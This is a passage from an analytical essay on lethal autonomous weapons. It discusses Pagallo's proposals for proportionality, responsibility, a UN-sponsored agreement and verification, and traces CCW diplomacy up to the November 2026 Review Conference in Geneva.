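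Sharkey suggested instead that robots operate only in areas of heavy fighting, sometimes called kill boxes, where an army can reasonably presume that civilians have fled. Lin and colleagues would also allow them at guarded perimeters, as long as there are clear warnings and barriers that would stop a child from wandering in. Similar limits on targets and areas have since appeared in draft treaty texts. These limits reduce the number of civilians a robot meets, but the old and the sick often cannot flee, and they keep their legal protection if they stay. A kill box would not have helped the soldiers in Sparrow's case either, because a column trying to surrender is likely to be where the fighting is.

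Schulzke would set the robot's threshold for firing so that it attacks only the most clearly hostile targets. The argument for trusting it to attack even these is that robots do not suffer from most of the impairments that distort human judgment in combat. The robot in the illustration could still attack the mortar while its crew was firing, but it would have to let the crew go if they packed up and drove away. This is a real military disadvantage, though probably one that a rich army can accept.

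But Schulzke also warns against using robots for counterinsurgency, because they may alienate the local population and escalate the hostilities. A robot could therefore follow the rules in each attack and still make the war harder to win. Avoiding counterinsurgency would be a serious restriction, since the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which did much to spread military robots, were largely counterinsurgencies by 2011.

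### How the fighting can ruin the cause

Pagallo distinguishes two tests of proportionality, P1 for the war as a whole and P2 for the force used within it. He argues that violating P2 can make a war fail P1 when it would otherwise have passed, but that restraint in the fighting cannot justify a futile war.

This makes sense because the harm done in the fighting is part of the evil that P1 weighs. Suppose that a war would save 10,000 people from a massacre and that, properly fought, it would kill 4,000. If the army carries out 4,000 attacks and its robots kill two more people than necessary in each, the total rises to 12,000, which is more than the war saves. (Real judgments of proportionality involve more than counting lives, but the structure is the same.)

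Pagallo compares the use of military robots to nuclear war. A country that has lost a province to an invader has a just cause for fighting, but if it can win the province back only through a nuclear exchange that kills tens of millions, the war cannot be proportionate. The comparison is imperfect because everyone knows roughly what a nuclear weapon will do to a city, whereas the harm a robot will do depends on its software and on how the army uses it. Robots would make a war with a just cause disproportionate, as nuclear weapons do, only if they were expected to kill far too many people.

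Lin and colleagues cite the 1969 "Soccer War" between Honduras and El Salvador as a massive war over a small wrong. If they are right, perfectly restrained robots on both sides would have made the war less terrible, but neither side would have had a good enough reason to fight it.

A government must apply P1 when it decides to go to war, so excessive force can count against that decision only if the government could have expected it, for example because it planned to send untested robots. If the excess was unforeseeable, the decision may still have been justified, and P1 then bears on whether to continue the war. The link between excessive force and P1 is stronger in ethics than in law. War crimes by a country's robots do not turn its self-defence into aggression, although customary law does require self-defence to be proportionate.

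### Whether robots make war easier to start

Peter Asaro objected that robots would embolden political leaders. A government loses less support when fewer of its soldiers die, so it may choose to fight where it would otherwise have negotiated. Pagallo answers that the just causes of war stay the same. Lin and colleagues had similarly replied that using robots does not affect whether a war is in self-defence, is a last resort or achieves more good than evil.

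This does not answer Asaro's objection, which is about incentives. He is predicting what leaders will do, and pointing out that the rules forbid it does not refute his prediction. If someone started selling a cheap tool that opened any lock, the law on burglary would stay the same, but there would probably be more burglaries.

Lin and colleagues give the better reply that the objection would also apply to body armour, longer-range missiles and battlefield medicine, which all reduce losses for the side that has them. If that were a reason to reject robots, armies ought to give up their armour and fight with bayonets. Reducing one side's losses is therefore not a sufficient reason to ban a technology. But it may still be a reason to worry, and the effect may be larger for robots. With enough of them, a government might not have to send people to the front and explain why some of them died,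 as it still must when it buys better armour.

Drones provide some evidence for Asaro. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, cites an estimate that drones were used in over 98% of targeted killings away from battlefields in roughly the decade before 2015. The United States probably would not have sent soldiers on all those missions if it had had no drones. But this evidence concerns individual strikes rather than decisions to invade a country.

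Pagallo's answer also fits poorly with the link between P1 and P2. If the way an army fights can make a war disproportionate, then the decision to fight with robots can affect whether the war is justified. Robots don't change which causes are just, as Pagallo could reply, but proportionality is a separate condition that a justified war must also meet.

The link can even make a war easier to justify. Suppose that freeing 500 hostages would kill 5,000 people with an ordinary army and 200 with robots. The cause is the same, but only the robot war could be proportionate. Reliable robots would therefore increase the number of wars that a government could justify, and some of those wars might be worth fighting. But a government that overestimated its robots would think it could justify wars that it couldn't, and the people who wanted the war would often make the estimate.

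The philosopher Heather Roff argued in 2015 that even a defensive war fails the test of proportionality if the defender plans to use autonomous weapons. Phillips sets out this argument to reject it. Roff's argument relies on Thomas Hurka's account of proportionality, in which every foreseeable harm counts against a war, but only benefits connected with the just cause count in its favour. For example, damage to the economy is a reason not to fight, even though a boost to the economy would not be a reason to fight.

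Roff argues that if the invader meets only robots, it destroys only property, and nobody may kill people over property. Phillips rightly replies that the defender is protecting its territory, not just its machines. But Roff also argues that autonomous weapons would increase the enemy's hatred and make peace harder to reach, as American drones did in Pakistan and Yemen by helping terrorist groups recruit. They would also set off an arms race that made further wars more likely.

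Phillips accepts, much as Pagallo does, that the means of fighting affect whether going to war is proportionate. They disagree about how much harm to expect. Phillips argues that any one-sided advantage causes resentment, and that most recent wars, in which states fight armed groups, were already so unequal that autonomous weapons might add little. This is plausible for Afghanistan, but less so for a war between two states of similar strength where only one has autonomous weapons.

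On the arms race, Phillips replies that governments must still treat war as a last resort, and that the states able to build such weapons are mostly large, stable democracies with plenty of oversight. The appeal to last resort has the same flaw as Pagallo's answer to Asaro, because it assumes that leaders will follow the rule they are tempted to break. The appeal to oversight at least offers a mechanism, but Malik and colleagues' findings on autonomous cyber weapons suggest that this oversight is weaker than Phillips assumes. The technology will also spread beyond democracies.

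Phillips finds a different problem more serious. For a war to be just, a proper authority must decide to wage it, a condition that goes back to Aquinas. Suppose that a state leaves autonomous weapons unsupervised along a border in peacetime, with instructions to deal with threats. They attack an armed group and a war begins, although no government chose to start it. In 2008 Lin and colleagues thought it exceedingly unlikely that robots would start a war, even inadvertently, in the near or medium term. Deploying the weapons seems to count as the government's choice if the instruction is narrow, such as shooting down missiles aimed at a particular town, but this is much less convincing for an instruction as broad as "deal with threats". Pagallo's strict responsibility would let a court hold the political leaders to account afterwards, but would not mean that any of them had decided to go to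 war.

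## The United Nations agreement that Pagallo called for

Strict responsibility applies only after a robot has done harm. Pagallo wanted a treaty to limit the harm beforehand. In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), he observes that international law does not set the conditions for using robot soldiers, and proposes that the United Nations sponsor an agreement that does. The agreement would fix parameters, clauses and rules of engagement, and set up monitoring and verification so that outsiders could find the human decision behind what a robot did. The abstract of Pagallo's 2011 article does not mention such an agreement, so 2013 is the earliest date that can safely be given for the idea.

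Calling the general rules of IHL "silent" is slightly too strong, but they leave many questions open. Since the 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to circle behind the front line until it detects an enemy radar, and then dive into it. The rules on distinction and precautions do not specify how many hours such a drone may search, how large an area it may cover, whether someone must be able to call it back, or how many test flights it needs first. Two armies could answer all of these questions differently and both claim, in good faith, to be obeying the law.

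Putting rules of engagement in a treaty would be unusual. Militaries keep much of theirs secret, because an enemy who knows what they may not shoot at can hide behind it. A treaty could probably set only the outer limits, such as allowing a certain type of drone to attack radars but never people.

Verification is the most ambitious part of the agreement. Suppose the drone destroys the weather radar at a civilian airport. A general approved radars as a class of target, a contractor set how closely a signal must match, an ally supplied the map, and a captain pressed the launch button. Without reliable records, a court could not tell who decided what.

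### Why Pagallo left the hardest question to politics

Pagallo leaves it to political compromise whether states should ever let a machine kill entirely on its own. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about how to resolve hard cases, in which lawyers dispute what the law requires. Ronald Dworkin held that a good enough judge could find the right answer in the principles of existing law. H. L. A. Hart thought that the rules sometimes don't settle the matter, and that somebody then has to choose between conflicting interests. Pagallo's position on automated killing is close to Hart's, which seems reasonable because the diplomats who drafted the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols assumed that people would do the fighting.

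By 2017 Pagallo had developed the argument further by contrasting civil and criminal law. Judges in civil cases can often stretch an existing rule to cover a new machine, but criminal law allows punishment only under an explicit rule that was already in force at the time of the act. Legislators therefore have to act, both nationally and internationally, if they want to punish conduct that existing crimes do not cover, such as sending out untested robots.

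He also argued that the choice to hand decisions to machines depends on how predictable and reliable they are, and may also depend on how far people share the values at stake. The stronger the social cohesion, the more risk a society can accept from systems that nobody can fully predict.

In war, this means that states at odds with one another should accept little risk from each other's robots, because they have very little cohesion. That is a reason for strict rules, but the same lack of cohesion makes it hard to agree on any. Another problem is whose agreement counts, since the citizens of a close-knit country might happily accept the risks of a robot army when most of the people it could kill by mistake live elsewhere.

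### Other proposals of the time

Pagallo repeats the question of whether lethal force should ever be "fully automated", which Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised in a report to the General Assembly in August 2010. Alston also used that report to urge the Secretary-General to convene a group of experts on robotic weapons. His report to the Human Rights Council that May had dealt with targeted killings, largely by drones that people fly. Alston was asking for a discussion, whereas Pagallo already had an idea of what the result should contain.

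In November 2012 Human Rights Watch went much further and called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. Two days later the Pentagon issued its directive, which allowed such weapons in principle but required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2013 Christof Heyns, Alston's successor, took a middle course and asked every state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots until an international framework for them existed.

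In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, the American law professors Anderson and Waxman (2012) made the most direct challenge to proposals like Pagallo's. They assume that automation arrives gradually. A sentry robot might at first only wake the guards, then aim a gun for them, and years later fire it, with no single moment at which it changed from a tool into a robot soldier. Announcing the paper on the law blog Opinio Juris (2012), Anderson wrote that grand treaties are poorly suited to gradual change because their drafters have to predict where the technology will end up, and may guess wrong. Sweeping declarations can restate the basic principles of the law of war but give little help with specific machines.

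This is a good objection to a treaty that tries to define a fully autonomous robot, but a weaker one to Pagallo's parameters. A limit of six hours and ten square kilometres makes sense for any drone that picks its own targets, whatever software it runs. Pagallo later recommended laws that address a technology without favouring one way of building it. States could also keep the numbers in an annex and revise them every few years. The objection does show that somebody would have to keep revising them, and states have found it hard to reach even a first agreement.

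Softer instruments, such as codes of conduct and changes to national policy, were also available. They are quicker to adopt than a United Nations agreement, but a government can also abandon them quickly.

There is no sign that Pagallo's proposal influenced the diplomacy that followed. The pressure came mainly from campaigners. According to Human Rights Watch, a new coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, began pressing states in 2013 to discuss the weapons. Pagallo had little sympathy for the campaign and later cited it as an example of likening a machine's autonomy to a human being's. His criticism seems to miss the campaign's main demand, which is for human control over the use of force. There were good reasons to ban landmines even though they, like these robots, have no free will.

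### What states did from 2014 to 2025

States discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. They held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and began formal talks in 2017.

In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should assess and reduce risks while they design, test and deploy the weapons. Another principle is that the technology should not be treated as if it were human, which Pagallo would presumably have welcomed.

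In 2023 the parties told their expert group to draw up elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. By 2025 the group's Dutch chair had circulated a draft with two tiers. Under the first, states would not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Under the second, they would regulate all other autonomous weapons, partly by limiting the kinds of target and the area and duration of an operation. The second tier is close to the agreement Pagallo called for.

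The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, also took up the subject, though it cannot impose a treaty on anyone. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Another resolution passed a year later by 166 votes to 3 and led to consultations in New York in 2025. Russia voted against both. The United States voted for the first, but by late 2025 it was also voting against such resolutions.

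### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of that year. On the opening day, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia looked set to resist even starting negotiations.

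They were in a small minority. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count halfway through the week. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a *Guardian* report, puts the number at more than 100. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year, but a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had wider support.

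But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors, but it follows the wording closely. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. By Thursday evening all the important words in the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term few people in the room could explain.

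The majority then made several concessions overnight. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, and the majority dropped the presumption that it would be a protocol. At about two in the morning the text still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were gone.

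On Saturday morning, states adopted a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and they have until 2028 to do so. The instrument's content and legal status remain open. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

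Calling the new mandate half empty seems generous. The 2023 mandate had already asked for elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The new one drops "elements", so states are at least supposed to produce a complete text, but after three more years of work they have still not decided whether it will be binding. The *Guardian*'s remark that the CCW has passed no new weapons law in 30 years is only roughly right, since the parties tightened the rules on mines in 1996 and adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003. Neither is much of a precedent for restricting a weapon that the strongest armies are eager to buy.

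### Why states disagree

Russia has argued for years that existing IHL is sufficient, and that new rules are premature while states cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. India has also called a treaty premature. The United States has preferred national policies and voluntary commitments, such as the political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023. Military interest is also behind these arguments. ABC News describes both Russia and the United States as wanting a freer hand to develop autonomous weapons. In Ukraine, where each side jams the other's radio links, a drone that can finish its attack without an operator is an advantage.

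The claim that existing law is sufficient is weak when applied to the radar-hunting drone. Everyone agrees that the drone must not hit civilians. The dispute is about how long it may operate, over what area and after what tests, and present law gives no figures for these. The point about definitions is stronger, because a definition broad enough to cover a drone that hunts people may also cover the Phalanx gun, which many navies rely on against missiles. It is probably best to write different rules for different targets and places, as the 2025 draft began to do, rather than to look for one line between robots and other weapons.

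The effect of a ban depends on how it defines the weapons. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban, but its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started and that go on learning beyond what people expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, and a ban in those terms would leave almost every weapon under discussion legal.

Supporters of a treaty reply that autonomous weapons raise entirely new problems and that a weapon is easier to restrict before armies depend on it. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." If the activists are right, there is still some time to agree on restrictions, though probably not much.

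Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now look outside the CCW. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, a group of states led by Canada negotiated the 1997 Ottawa Convention outside it, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty on nuclear weapons, and the result would still fit Pagallo's description of an agreement sponsored by the United Nations.

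However, the United States, Russia and China joined none of these treaties. A ban can still make a weapon disreputable, and the United States stopped using anti-personnel mines almost entirely for many years. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the Ottawa Convention because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Autonomous drones are more useful than mines, so countries would probably be more tempted to leave a treaty that banned them.

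### Pagallo's list in 2026

States have moved furthest on the conditions of use. The 2025 draft contained the right kind of limits, but it left each state to choose the figures. The expert group's final report, from September 2026, was weaker. Løvold calls it heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia. The November mandate does not require the next text to contain any prohibitions or restrictions.

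Under the 2019 principles, as in Pagallo's view, a robot cannot take the blame. But the principles are much less strict on commanders than his rule, because they refer back to existing law.

Both the principles and the draft give each state the duty to carry out its own tests. Neither specifies a standard for passing, an outside examiner or a penalty for skipping the tests. Pagallo wanted skipping them to be a war crime.

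The CCW has almost no means of verification. It has no inspectors, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation that visits factories and counts stockpiles. Autonomy is also much harder to inspect than nerve gas. A software update can remove a drone's need for an operator's approval without changing anything visible on the outside. An inspector would have to read the code to be certain, which no army is likely to allow.

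One way to avoid this problem is to check attacks rather than weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and deposit a short digital fingerprint of it with an international body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the attack, but if the army later altered the record, it would no longer match the fingerprint. After the strike on the airport, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint.

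This comes closer than anything in the CCW texts to what Pagallo wanted from verification. But it depends on the army handing over the record, which would show that the captain approved the target but not whether the captain understood what was on the screen. If the drone had chosen the radar by itself, the record would contain no approval of that target, and investigators would have to work back to the people who approved the launch.
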